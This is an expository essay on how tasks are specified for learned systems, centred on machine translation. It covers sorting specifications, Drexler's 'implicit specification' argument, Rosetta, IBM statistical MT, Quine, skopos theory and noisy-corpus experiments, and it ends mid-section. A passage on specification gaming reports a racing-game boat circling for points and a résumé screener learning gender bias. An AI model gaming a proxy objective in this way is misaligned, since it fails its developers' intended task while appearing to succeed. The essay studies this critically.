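# Implicit and Formal Task Specification in Machine Translation and Other Learned Systems

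## What it is to specify a task, and the claim about translation

A task specification is whatever determines which outputs of a system count as doing its task correctly. For some programs it is a short formula, but for other tasks nobody has written a formula and the system learns from examples. One such task is machine translation, the conversion of text from one human language into another by computer. In 2019 Eric Drexler, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used translation to argue that an AI system can keep firmly to a task that nobody has formally defined. The argument matters beyond translation because of an old worry that no one can write down precisely what very capable AI systems should do.

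### Sorting, a task with a complete definition

Sorting a list of numbers into ascending order is about as well defined as a task can be. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter from an online textbook on proving programs correct, gives the whole specification in two clauses. The output must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it holds the same elements, each as many times as before. And the output must be in order, meaning that no element exceeds the next. A function $f$ is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list $l$,

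$$\text{Permutation}(l, f(l)) \;\wedge\; \text{sorted}(f(l)).$$

Neither clause alone specifies sorting. A program that always returned the empty list would satisfy the ordering clause, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the permutation clause. Together, the clauses allow only one correct output for each list of numbers. For example, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 has to become 1, 1, 3, 4, 5.

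This is a formal specification, a statement in mathematics or logic that a machine can use to check an output or a whole program without further human judgement. It doesn't prescribe a method, so the same two clauses apply to the chapter's program, which inserts elements one at a time into an already sorted list, and to programs in other textbooks that swap elements inside an array. The chapter's exercises lead the reader to a proof that insertion sort meets the clauses on every possible list, which testing could not establish.

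A formal definition can still be the wrong one. If the permutation clause required only that every element of the output occur somewhere in the input, a program could return 1, 2, 2 for the list 1, 5, 2. Course material from Princeton University raises the question of how to prove that a specification is right, as opposed to proving that a program meets it. Software Foundations answers by writing a second definition of "sorted" (for any two positions in the list, the earlier element is no larger than the later one) and proving the two definitions equivalent. This makes a mistake less likely, but it cannot show that either definition matches what people mean by sorting. A person has to check that by reading the clauses and recognising the idea, which for sorting takes a few seconds and leads to no dispute.

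A task can have many right answers and still be formally specified, so the fact that a sentence has many good translations does not by itself rule out a formal specification of translation. Brown University's *Sortacle*, a programming assignment, has students sort a list of people by age. Where two people share an age, either order is correct, so a test that demands one particular list will reject correct programs. The students therefore write a checker, called an oracle, that tests whether the output stands in the right relation to the input. The assignment gives square roots as a simpler example. A program may answer 2 or −2 for the square root of 4, and squaring the answer confirms either one. A formal test needs a relation between input and output that a program can compute, and that relation may allow one output or many.

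### What translation lacks

For translation, the relation would be something like "means the same as the original and reads naturally in the other language". People have tried to define it formally, but no developer has a checker for it like the ones Brown's students write in an afternoon.

Engineers who test translation software call this the oracle problem. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) attributes it to the huge range of possible inputs and the shortage of labelled answers. A common workaround is metamorphic testing, in which the tester compares a system's outputs on related inputs without needing to know the right answer to any of them. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) assumes that certain phrases should have similar translations wherever they appear, and used this assumption to find 123 erroneous translations in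 Google Translate and 142 in Bing Microsoft Translator. The method in *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) removes contextual material from a sentence and assumes that the core meaning remains.

Partial formal tests exist and catch real errors in commercial systems, but they are much too weak to define the task. A program that translated every English phrase as the same French word would be perfectly consistent across contexts. A correct translation may also translate an ambiguous phrase differently in two places.

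### How developers build a translation system

Developers have no definition to work from, so they use examples. In *Machine Translation*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the standard five-part recipe for a dedicated translation system.

Developers start with a parallel corpus, a collection of texts paired with their translations. Europarl, taken from the proceedings of the European Parliament, holds between 400,000 and 2 million sentences from each of 21 languages. ParaCrawl, gathered from the web, holds 223 million sentence pairs between English and 23 other EU languages. Developers match the sentences across languages and discard pairs that look wrong, such as those so alike that somebody probably copied the text instead of translating it.

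The system is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An encoder turns the source sentence into arrays of numbers. A decoder uses those arrays and the part of the translation produced so far to assign a probability to each possible next token.

At the start these probabilities are worthless. Training adjusts the parameters so as to improve a single number, the training objective. For a source sentence $x$ whose human translation in the corpus consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, training lowers the quantity

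$$-\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the network gives high probability to the very words that the human translator chose. The formula contains no term for meaning.

A trained network gives some probability to an enormous number of possible sentences, and decoding picks one of them. Taking the most likely token at every step often gives a bad result, because a promising first word may have only poor continuations. Most systems use beam search, which keeps a small fixed number of partial translations at each step, usually five to ten, and drops the rest.

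Human raters then judge the translations for adequacy (how much of the meaning came through) and fluency (how well the result reads). Raters are slow and expensive, so developers rely on quality metrics, programs that score translations automatically. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that a system's output shares with a reference translation, a human translation used as the standard of comparison. COMET is a model trained on human ratings. Jurafsky and Martin regard automatic metrics as temporary stand-ins for human evaluation, less accurate but useful for testing whether a change to the system has helped.

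The running example is "The green witch arrived", which should become "Llegó la bruja verde". The Spanish sentence puts the verb first and the adjective after the noun. In a system of this kind, the network learns both changes from the sentence pairs, without a programmer writing a rule for either.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI may arrive as a collection of AI services, each delivering bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time, and need not be a single agent with its own goals. In Section 21, he uses translation to answer the narrower question of whether developers must limit a system's knowledge to limit its behaviour.

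Drexler grants that developers can limit a system's competence by limiting its knowledge, for example by splitting a broad task among components that each know little. General-purpose translation does not allow this, because a system that matched human translators on any text would need to know about people's motives, sports, cultural references and technical subjects, and developers have strong incentives to keep adding such knowledge. Strict divisions between subjects would not work either, because a module for translating texts on the history of chemistry would benefit from models trained on chemistry and from models trained on general history. He therefore expects developers to draw soft boundaries for the sake of efficiency.

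Drexler's evidence comes from Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017. One of them handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than the version for a single pair. Researchers found that its internal encodings of sentences with the same meaning lay close together, whatever their language, and well apart from encodings of sentences with other meanings. Drexler takes this to suggest that the system represented meaning in a form largely independent of any one language. The network is tiny by present standards, but the argument does not depend on its size.

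Despite this open-ended knowledge, a translator's behaviour stays narrow. Drexler describes a translator as a function of type string → string, which takes in text and outputs text. He adds that such systems are not agents in any conventional sense, and attributes their focus to optimisation and training for one specific task. Developers can therefore restrict a system's competence by training it for a task, without having to restrict what it knows.

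The type string → string does not distinguish translation from other functions that turn text into text, so something else has to specify the task. The same type fits a spelling corrector, a chatbot and a program that writes threatening letters. Similarly, the sorting program in *Insertion Sort* has a type, from lists to lists, but a function of that type might reverse the list or throw it away, and only the two clauses make it a sorting function. The type does limit the channel through which the system can affect the world, which is a real safety property.

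In section 21.9, Drexler writes that the nature and scope of the translation task are implicit in parts of the development process such as the training data, objective functions, resource constraints and efficiency metrics. He finds no formal specification of what it means to translate a language, and no need to set formal bounds on the task. This is implicit specification, in which the developers' choices of data, objective, limits and tests fix the task without anyone stating it.

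That passage contains two claims that need different support. The first is that developers of these systems use no formal definition of translation. This is an observation, and the recipe above supports it. The second is that no such definition is needed, which is a judgement about results. It depends on how well the systems translate and how reliably they do nothing else. Here Drexler relies on the record of systems that, by the account he cites, were approaching the quality of average human translators.

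Drexler then applies the argument one level up, to the systems that build translators. Developers have partly automated this work, so that some systems develop network architectures and others train those architectures to produce the translators. He says the task of a system that develops architectures is "indirectly implicit in that same MT task", together with resource limits and efficiency measures that apply at the higher level.

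A hypothetical search program proposes a hundred networks, trains each for a day on the same parallel corpus, and keeps the one whose translations score best on sentences held back from training. Nobody has given the program a definition of translation or of a good architecture; it uses only a score that comes from the translation task. This matters to Drexler's larger picture, in which services that develop other services take over the work that many authors assign to a self-improving agent. If such a service can take its task from the product it is developing, nobody has to give it a broad goal like "make AI better". The service also inherits faults in the task's metric. If the metric overrates smooth sentences that omit part of the source, the search will favour networks that produce them.

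Drexler limits the claim himself, leaving open how many other tasks are like translation. He thinks the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if applied to unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations. In the next section, he acknowledges that criteria for human approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but "intractable for tasks that might have broad effects on human affairs". Others have since objected to the argument, and Drexler updated it in 2023, but the 2019 version was already more cautious than its slogan, "Strong task focus does not require formal task specification", might suggest.

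### An exact procedure and an undefined task

The phrase "no formal specification" is easy to misread, and someone could fairly object that nothing in machine translation is informal. The corpus is a definite file, the training objective is an equation, the network is a set of arithmetic operations, and beam search is a short algorithm. If the random numbers and the order of the calculations are fixed, a training run will produce the same network every time.

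This correctly describes the procedure, but the intended task lacks a formal definition. The intended task is what the developers or users want done, whether or not anyone has written it down. The training objective measures how much probability the network gave to one translator's wording, not whether a different wording would have been just as good, so an excellent paraphrase can score badly. Defining translation as whatever the trained network outputs would be formal and exact but useless, because the network could never make a mistake under that definition. The sorting clauses are useful because they don't depend on any sorting program, so a program can fail them.

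Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind gave these things separate names in September 2018, when they divided specification into ideal, design and revealed. Their post was the first on the company's safety research blog, as Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Within two months, Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, passed on the distinction between "revealed" and "ideal" to a mailing list of safety engineers and remarked that the problem is not peculiar to machine learning or even to software.

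Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, define three kinds of specification using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, in which the robot moves the mug to its new place in good time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is the robot's observed behaviour. If that behaviour differs from the ideal, the formula may have left something out.

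With sorting, the ideal and design specifications are practically the same, since the two clauses state what people want and a proof guarantees that the program satisfies them on every input. With translation, the ideal is a good translation for the particular reader, and it exists only in the judgement of people who know both languages. The design specification is exact and consists of the corpus, the objective, the decoding procedure, and the limits and metrics that guided the developers. Rudner and Toner apply the term to the objective function, but it clearly covers data too, because their own image classification example, to misclassify as few images as possible in a given training set, specifies nothing until someone supplies the set. The revealed specification of a translator is the translations it produces.

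In these terms, Drexler's claim is that the revealed specification can come close to the ideal specification when the design specification is exact and the ideal one is unwritten. Rudner and Toner describe learning from human demonstrations as an established way around the specification problem, and a parallel corpus is a large collection of such demonstrations. Its translators applied their knowledge sentence by sentence without formalising it. Rudner and Toner note that the method is limited to what people can demonstrate.

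They also observe that machine learning has advanced most on tasks where a good enough proxy is fairly easy to find, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from translation. Few tasks have hundreds of millions of worked examples, but translation does because people translated for their own purposes long before anyone wanted training data. Europarl, for example, is built from proceedings that the European Parliament needed in many languages anyway.

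Where the proxy is poor, a system can meet the design specification and miss the ideal one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compare it to a student who copies someone else's homework for the reward. Rudner and Toner describe a case in which a designer had written a bad reward for a boat in a racing game. The boat earned the most points by circling in a harbour, where it repeatedly caught fire, and it never finished the race.

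Amazon's tool for screening résumés is a closer parallel to translation, since its task was implicit in examples. According to Rudner and Toner, the company trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired and used it to rate applicants from one to five stars. Nobody defined a strong candidate. The tool learned to favour applicants who resembled past hires, and it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice. By Drexler's standard the tool was well focused, because it took in résumés, produced ratings, and performed only the task implicit in its data. But that task was not the one Amazon intended, and its engineers took several months to notice, whereas a bilingual reader can often spot a bad translation after reading one sentence.

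## Attempts to define translation formally

A formal definition of translation may be possible, even though developers of today's translators work without one. Linguists and engineers have made serious attempts to write one. One of the most thorough began in 1980, when Jan Landsbergen started work on a system called Rosetta at the Philips research laboratories in Eindhoven. Unlike a neural translator, Rosetta came with a definition of translation that a program could apply.

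### Rosetta's definition

The project took its way of describing a language from the logician Richard Montague. A grammar consists of basic expressions and rules for combining them, and each expression and rule has a meaning. In *Machine Translation Based on Logically Isomorphic Montague Grammars*, Landsbergen (1982) proposed writing such grammars for several languages in parallel. Every basic expression and every rule in one grammar must have at least one counterpart with the same meaning in each of the others. Two sentences are translations of each other if they are built from corresponding basic expressions by applying corresponding rules in the same way.

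Schenk (1986), in *Idioms in the Rosetta Machine Translation System*, works through a small case. One English rule takes the noun "cat" and produces "the cat". A second rule takes that phrase and the verb "walk" and produces "the cat is walking". Their Dutch partners turn "kat" into "de kat", and then combine it with the verb "lopen" to produce "de kat loopt". With $R$ for the English rules and $R'$ for the Dutch ones,

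$$R_2(R_1(\text{cat}), \text{walk}) = \text{the cat is walking}$$

$$R'_2(R'_1(\text{kat}), \text{lopen}) = \text{de kat loopt}$$

Replacing every rule and every word with the name of its meaning gives the same expression in both cases:

$$M_2(M_1(\text{CAT}), \text{WALK})$$

The Rosetta team called this a semantic derivation tree, and the two sentences count as translations because they share it. The English rule inserts "is" and adds "-ing", while the Dutch rule does neither. The definition allows this difference because it compares only the steps used to build the sentences. Word order can differ for the same reason. In Landsbergen's example, an English rule puts "Italian" before "girl", while the corresponding Italian rule puts the adjective after the noun and makes it feminine, which gives "ragazza italiana".

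The general definition fits on one line. For a sentence $s$ of language $i$, an analysis function gives the set of its semantic derivation trees, with more than one tree if the sentence is ambiguous. A generation function gives all the sentences of language $j$ that a tree $e$ can produce. The translations of $s$ are then

$$\text{TRANS}_{ij}(s) = \{\, s' \mid \exists e:\; e \in \text{ANALYSIS}_i(s) \,\wedge\, s' \in \text{GENERATION}_j(e) \,\}.$$

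This specification is fully formal, because a program can decide whether a given pair of Dutch and English sentences satisfies it. Like the checker for sorting people by age, it allows several right answers.

Unlike the two clauses for sorting, Rosetta's formula has no content until someone supplies the grammars and dictionaries. *The Machine Translation System ROSETTA* (Appelo, 1986) reports that for the second version of the system these came to 14,000 lines of Pascal code for one language pair and 5,000 dictionary entries. *Compositional Translation Revisited* (Landsbergen, 1998) says the method guarantees that a translated sentence is grammatical and is true under the same conditions as the original, provided that the grammars are correct and correctly related. Someone has to check that condition rule by rule and word by word.

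### Where the parallel grammars strain

Idioms are an obvious difficulty because their meanings can't be worked out from their individual words. "Pete kicked the bucket", for example, can mean that Pete died. Storing an idiom as a fixed string of words also fails, because idioms inflect and allow other words inside them, as in "Pete broke Mary's heart". Schenk instead let a basic expression have a single meaning and an internal structure, and recorded which grammatical changes it allows. "Mary's heart was broken by Pete" keeps its idiomatic meaning, but "The bucket was kicked by Pete" has only its literal one. "Kick the bucket" can then correspond to the ordinary Dutch verb "doodgaan" (to die).

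The solution works, but it turns a flippant remark about death into a plain one. Landsbergen's later paper offers a partial remedy. Developers can choose logically equivalent pairs that also resemble each other in other respects, but they have to rely on intuition to choose them.

Some mismatches involve a change of grammatical category. The Spanish for "He has just arrived" is "El acaba de llegar", literally "he finishes to arrive", so the English adverb "just" corresponds to a Spanish verb. Conversely, the Dutch "Hij zwemt graag" is literally "he swims gladly", but the natural English is "He likes swimming", where the adverb "graag" has become the main verb. *The Rosetta Project* (Landsbergen, 1989) reports that the team had to add a special rule to the Dutch grammar for this case, which translation into German would presumably not have required.

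The other languages in the project also influenced how many meanings the team assigned to a Dutch sentence. "Hij werkte gisteren" can become "he worked yesterday" or "he was working yesterday" in English, and Spanish makes a similar distinction. The team therefore gave the Dutch sentence two derivations and treated it as ambiguous. Appelo concedes that a grammar written for Dutch alone might have treated it as unambiguous.

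According to Appelo, many basic expressions inevitably violate the matching principle because corresponding words in two languages often differ slightly in meaning, so translation requires some tolerance. The formula contains no measure of this tolerance. It defines the translation of sentences in terms of the translation of their smallest parts, and leaves the translation of those parts to the judgement of whoever compiles the dictionary.

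The team also could not prove that the system would translate every sentence it could analyse. Landsbergen blames the complexity of the rules, whose application depended on a phrase's internal structure as well as its category. *Completeness of compositional translation* describes the framework as a pair of algebras and proves that, in this model, an algorithm can determine whether every source expression has at least one grammatical translation. Huijsen, in work that Landsbergen summarises, obtains such proofs by using much simpler grammars and matching combinations of rules instead of single ones. This approach, which offers the strongest guarantees, is intended for controlled language, in which authors deliberately keep to a restricted grammar so that their text can be translated reliably.

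The project had modest results on ordinary sentences. Its 1994 book, *Compositional Translation*, describes an experiment in which the team translated 1,246 Dutch sentences into English and back, and found 57% of the results correct. That figure is hard to interpret, because a program that returned its input unchanged would score 100% on such a test.

Rosetta is still a counterexample to the claim that translation, by its nature, cannot be formally defined. It had a formal definition of translation for a fragment of a few languages, and within that fragment the definition ruled out many wrong answers. This is compatible with Drexler's weaker claim that a translator does not need such a definition to stay on task.

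### Interlinguas and the box in the pen

Rosetta used semantic derivation trees as an interlingua, an intermediate representation that a system produces from the source text and uses to generate the target text. The team designed the trees for a chosen set of languages, so they were not universal. A more ambitious plan is to use a logical language that is not tied to any natural language. Grammar writers for each language could then work independently, as long as they all translated into the same logic.

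Landsbergen had already argued in 1982 that analysers and generators are not really independent of each other. A powerful logic can express each meaning in infinitely many equivalent forms. An English analyser might produce one form while an Italian generator expects another, and no general procedure can reliably recognise that the two are equivalent. Designers avoid the problem by restricting analysers to forms that the generators can handle, which requires coordinating the two. The Rosetta project did this openly.

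A logical interlingua also loses whatever logic cannot express. "The cat chased the dog" and "The dog was chased by the cat" are true in the same situations, so a logic that records only truth conditions would represent them identically. A translator would want to keep the difference, since one sentence is about the cat and the other about the dog.

Even with a perfect interlingua, a system would still have to decide which meaning a sentence has. The philosopher Bar-Hillel (1960) illustrated this in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* with a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. Any competent reader immediately picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing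 or imaginable program could do so, because the reader relies on knowing the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which neither the dictionary nor the grammar contains.

Looking at neighbouring words doesn't solve the problem in general. Bar-Hillel considered an English-to-French system that chooses "plume" (a writing pen) whenever "inkstand" is nearby. It would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrongly.

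His colleagues replied that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this amounted to asking for a universal encyclopedia, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". He argued that the facts people know cannot be listed in full. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. A machine would have to draw such inferences whenever a person would, and nobody had a serious proposal for making it do so. He admitted that he had no idea how often sentences requiring this knowledge occur, but even one is enough to require a human editor if the output is to match a qualified translator's.

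Bar-Hillel's forecast about machines has held up poorly. Current language models correctly interpret "pen" in his example as a playpen, although the example is so famous that this is weak evidence on its own. They acquired their knowledge from text, without anyone compiling an encyclopedia. Drexler's argument assumes translators with broad knowledge of this kind.

The example still counts against a compact definition of translation, because anyone checking a French version of the sentence needs to know how big boxes and pens are. Rosetta avoided the issue by defining *possible* translations, those that linguistic knowledge alone permits. If its dictionary contained both senses of "pen", such a system would return both versions, and both would be correct by definition, including the one that puts a toy box inside a ballpoint pen. For a later version, Appelo planned either to confine the system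 to one specialised domain and give it knowledge of that domain, or to ask the author which meaning was intended. A definition that selected the right version without such help would have to include a theory of what people are likely to mean.

### Probability instead of equivalence

Researchers at IBM tried to define translation without describing meaning. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) starts from the position that every sentence in one language is a possible translation of every sentence in the other. Some translations are very improbable, such as a French sentence about brushing one's teeth in the morning for "President Lincoln was a good lawyer".

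Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, a longer paper from 1993, write $\Pr(f \mid e)$ for the probability that a translator who is given the English string $e$ will produce the French string $f$. To translate from French into English, they imagine that the French author had an English sentence in mind, and look for the English sentence with the highest probability given the French. By Bayes' theorem,

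$$\Pr(e \mid f) = \frac{\Pr(e)\,\Pr(f \mid e)}{\Pr(f)}.$$

The French sentence is given, so the denominator is the same for every candidate and has no effect on the choice. What remains is the formula that the paper calls the Fundamental Equation of Machine Translation:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} \; \Pr(e)\,\Pr(f \mid e).$$

The first factor measures how likely the string is as English, and the second measures how well it accounts for the French. A good translation needs a high product of the two. A jumble of the right English words scores well on the second factor but badly on the first, while a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject does the opposite.

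"The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation" calls the equation "fanciful at best" as an account of how people translate, since a translator doesn't run through every English passage and multiply probabilities. The paper considers the equation completely adequate from a formal point of view, because $\Pr(f \mid e)$ is just an enormous table of numbers, and with the right numbers the equation can produce translations of any desired quality. That is true, but the right numbers are those that rank good translations highest, and the equation does not identify which translations are good.

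In practice the numbers come from a corpus. Canadian law requires the proceedings of parliament to be in both English and French, and the IBM team extracted about three million sentence pairs from them. One early experiment used 40,000 pairs to estimate some 81 million parameters. At the start, the model treated each of 9,000 French words as an equally likely translation of any English word. By the end, it assigned most of the probability for "the" to "le" and "la". The most probable translation of "hear" was "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!". That estimate is accurate for parliamentary proceedings but would be misleading for almost any other text.

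The formula therefore ranks sentences by probabilities estimated from a particular collection of translations. It does not define correctness, and the IBM researchers do not treat it as if it did. In their 1990 paper, they distinguish two causes of a bad translation. In a search error, the intended sentence has a higher probability but the search fails to find it. In a model error, the bad sentence has the higher probability, which means that the model is wrong. They warn that correcting a search error may only produce a sentence that is more probable and still incorrect, which could not happen if probability defined correctness.

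Even with perfect estimates of probability, the most probable translation would not always be the best, because most translators can make the same mistake and only one in a thousand might think of a brilliant solution.

The team judged success by a practical test. Mitchell's *Whether Something Works* describes a 1992 conference in Montreal where advocates of linguistic rules and advocates of statistics held a mock medieval disputation, with each speaker defending the other side's methods. Graeme Hirst asked how anyone could assess a system too complicated to understand, and Ron Kaplan replied that researchers should compare its behaviour with that of people. Drexler's claim about translation, made 27 years later, depends on the same kind of comparison. Mitchell has a reservation about how the statistical side won, because the new evaluation schemes compared machines with other machines instead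 of with human translators, and developers expected users to learn to live with "crummy" output.

### Quine's rival manuals

Rosetta and the logical interlinguas presuppose that two expressions can have the same meaning. The philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there is always a fact about whether they do. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of the rabbit and a brief stage of its life, and pointing to one means pointing to the others.

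To ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, the linguist must first decide which native expression means "the same as", and an unusual decision there can compensate for an unusual decision about "gavagai". Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other. In his view, no further fact makes one of them right.

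Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the usual gap between theory and evidence. Physical theories also go beyond the observations that support them, and few people conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. Quine answered that translation is different because the translation manuals would still conflict even if we knew every physical truth. They disagreed about whether facts about meaning have to be fixed by physical facts of the kind Quine accepted, and philosophers remain divided.

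Gareth Evans made a more specific reply in 1975, arguing that the ways words combine narrow the choice of translation. If "gavagai" meant an undetached rabbit part, speakers should accept "gavagai" combined with their word for "white" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they accept the combination only for white rabbits, "rabbit" is the better translation. A defender of Quine can also reinterpret the word for "white" as something like "part of a white animal", but that reading has to work everywhere else the word occurs. Evans thought that the defender would eventually have no workable reinterpretation left, but Quine's argument requires that there always be one.

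Quine's thesis still allows a formal definition of translation, because a specification can adopt one manual by stipulation, much as a country adopts one system of units. Rosetta's list of basic meanings would then be a convention, and a program could still check translations against it. But the definition could no longer be said to describe a relation that existed before anyone wrote the list. A parallel corpus involves a similar convention, because its translators all used the ordinary manual, which takes words for rabbits to refer to rabbits.

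### Translation for a purpose

Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer, two German translation scholars, also challenged the idea of a single correct relation between a translation and its source. In a 1984 book, they argued that whether a translation is right depends on its purpose, which Vermeer called by the Greek word *skopos*. In their view, faithfulness to the source text still matters, but the purpose determines what kind and how much.

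In a 1989 essay, Vermeer illustrates this with a lawsuit over a will that leaves money to two nephews. Because of an ink blot, the French text could mean that each nephew receives two hundred thousand francs ("à chacun deux cent mille francs") or one hundred thousand ("à chacun d'eux cent mille francs"). For a German court, the translator should explain both readings, perhaps in a note, because the judge has to rule on them. In a novel, a note would spoil the story, so the translator does better to invent a similar ambiguity that works in German. The same French words therefore need a different translation in each case.

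Critics objected that some texts, especially literary ones, have no purpose. Vermeer replied that preserving as much of the original as possible is itself a purpose, and often a suitable one for literature. A more serious worry is that the theory permits any translation a client asks for. If a publisher wanted a political essay to say the opposite of what its author wrote, a translator who reversed it would fully satisfy the theory. Christiane Nord, who works in the same tradition, therefore added a requirement of loyalty, under which the translator has obligations to the author and the readers as well as to the client. This rules out the reversed essay, but loyalty is a moral notion that also needs interpreting.

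None of this rules out a formal definition in principle. Rosetta's formula could take the purpose of the translation as an extra argument, alongside the source text and the translation. But the values of that argument would be hard to state formally, since "for a judge who must decide between the readings" is no easier to formalise than the will itself.

### What clients and translators agree in advance

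Professional translators have to determine the purpose of each translation, and standards bodies have published practical guidance for doing so. In 2012 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 11669, which lists 21 parameters for the client and translator to agree on, including audience, purpose, register, style, terminology and file format. One parameter, content correspondence, covers whether the client wants a full translation or a summary, and how far to adapt the text to local conventions. ASTM F2575, an American standard, takes the same approach and treats quality as the degree to which a translation meets the agreed specifications.

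A hospital might order a Polish version of a leaflet about fever in children. The audience is parents with no medical training, the purpose is to help them decide whether to call a doctor, and the register is plain and polite. The hospital wants the whole text translated, using an approved list of medical terms, in the same file format as the original. A program can check the file format and detect fairly well whether the approved terms appear. But a reader has to judge whether a worried parent will understand the leaflet, even if a quality-scoring scheme later turns that judgment into a number.

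Such a specification is explicit and structured but not formal. It falls between the formal clauses that define sorting and a task defined only by examples. People can write down much of what they want from a translation even without a formal definition of the task. Users of language models now write something similar when they state an audience and a purpose in a prompt.

A recent philosophical definition is meant to work without parameters. Under this definition, a translation succeeds if and only if it conveys the meaning of the source sufficiently well and is grammatical in the target language. The first condition does not require complete equivalence, which even human translators achieve only in simple cases. This is sensible, but it makes success depend almost entirely on what counts as "sufficiently well".

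Suppose the leaflet warns parents not to give aspirin to children under 16, and the Polish version warns them not to give it to young children. The translation is adequate for a researcher who wants to know roughly what the leaflet covers, but the parent of a fourteen-year-old might do harm by relying on it. Because the source and output are the same for both readers, a test based only on the two texts cannot give the right result for each of them. The definition also does not settle which parts of meaning matter. Vermeer's court needs the will's ambiguity preserved, but a nephew who only wants to know whether he has inherited something does not.

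The grammatical condition looks easier to formalise, and Rosetta's definition guaranteed it when the grammars were correct, but it rejects some good translations. If a character in a novel speaks broken English, a translator who gives him flawless Polish loses something the author intended. Adding "unless the source is ungrammatical for a reason" would allow for this case, but someone would have to recognise the reason. The clauses for sorting need no such exceptions, and they have no counterpart to "sufficiently", because a list with one number out of place is unsorted.

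## How training data fix what counts as translating

Developers of neural translators rely on a parallel corpus to define what counts as a good enough translation. If the corpus specifies the task, changing only its sentence pairs should change what the system does. Several groups have tried this, and quite small changes to the data produced systems that mostly stopped translating.

### Teaching a translator to copy

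Text from the web makes a noisy corpus. For *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) checked 200 German–English sentence pairs from raw ParaCrawl data by hand and accepted only 23% of them. In 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other, in 20% both were in the same language, and in 4% the two sides were identical. When they added an equal amount of this raw data to their clean text, a neural system's BLEU score fell from 27.2 to 17.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The score of a statistical system of the kind that grew out of IBM's work rose slightly.

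To find out which fault did the damage, they created each one separately. They started with a clean corpus of about 83 million tokens per language, taken from the European Parliament, news commentary and EU press releases. They then added faulty pairs equal to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100% of the corpus's size, trained a German-to-English system on each mixture, and scored every system on the same news articles.

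The neural network coped with most of the faults. Doubling the corpus with randomly mismatched sentences cost it 1.9 points, and doubling it with scrambled English cost 1.1. Untranslated sentences, with the same German text on both sides, were far worse:

| Untranslated German pairs added (% of clean corpus) | Neural system (BLEU) | Statistical system (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
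| 10 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 23.4 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 21.1 |

At the 5% level, only one training pair in 21 was a copy, but the neural system lost more than a third of its score. At the 20% level, where one pair in six was a copy, 60% of its outputs on the test articles were exact copies of the German input. The statistical systems copied at most one sentence in the whole test.

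Copying was a correct answer according to the corpus, because some of its examples paired a German sentence with an identical copy instead of a translation. The language of the copies also mattered. When Khayrallah and Koehn put the same English sentence on both sides, the neural system never lost more than half a BLEU point, because those examples taught it to copy English input and the test contained only German.

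Random mismatches probably do less harm than copies because they contain no rule to learn, whereas copying is a rule that is easier to learn than translation. The scores during training are consistent with this explanation. They rose at first, as the network learned to translate, and then fell as it learned to copy.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) explains how a minority of the training examples can determine the majority of the outputs. If 1% of the training pairs are copies and a certain sentence has 200 equally good translations, a network that matches the data perfectly gives the copy a probability of 1% and each translation about 0.5%. The copy is then the single most likely output, even though the network is 99 times as likely to translate as to copy. With 1% copies, this happens once a sentence has about a hundred equally likely translations, which a long sentence easily has.

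*Making the Most of your Model* reports 2018 measurements by Ott and colleagues that agree with the arithmetic. When beam search kept 20 partial translations at each step, making copies 1% of the data lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU points. With 10% copies, every decoding method they tried lost more than half its score, except the simplest, which takes the most likely token each time. The corpus alone therefore doesn't fix the task, because the same network can translate or copy depending on how developers pick its output.

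Khayrallah and Koehn also tested a second fault, adding German–French pairs until half the target sentences in training were French. Nothing in the input indicated which language to produce, yet surprisingly only 6.7% of the outputs were in French. They suggest this is because the French pairs came from EU publications, while the test articles more closely resembled the clean corpus. If they are right, the network had in effect learned to choose the output language by subject matter, a rule that nobody intended and that an ordinary test on news would hardly reveal. The copied pairs offered no such cue because they came from the clean corpus itself.

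These results are dated in that they come from networks with an older design than today's translators. They also show that discarding near-identical pairs, a routine step that developers would normally call cleaning, is part of specifying the task.

### Translating into the wrong language

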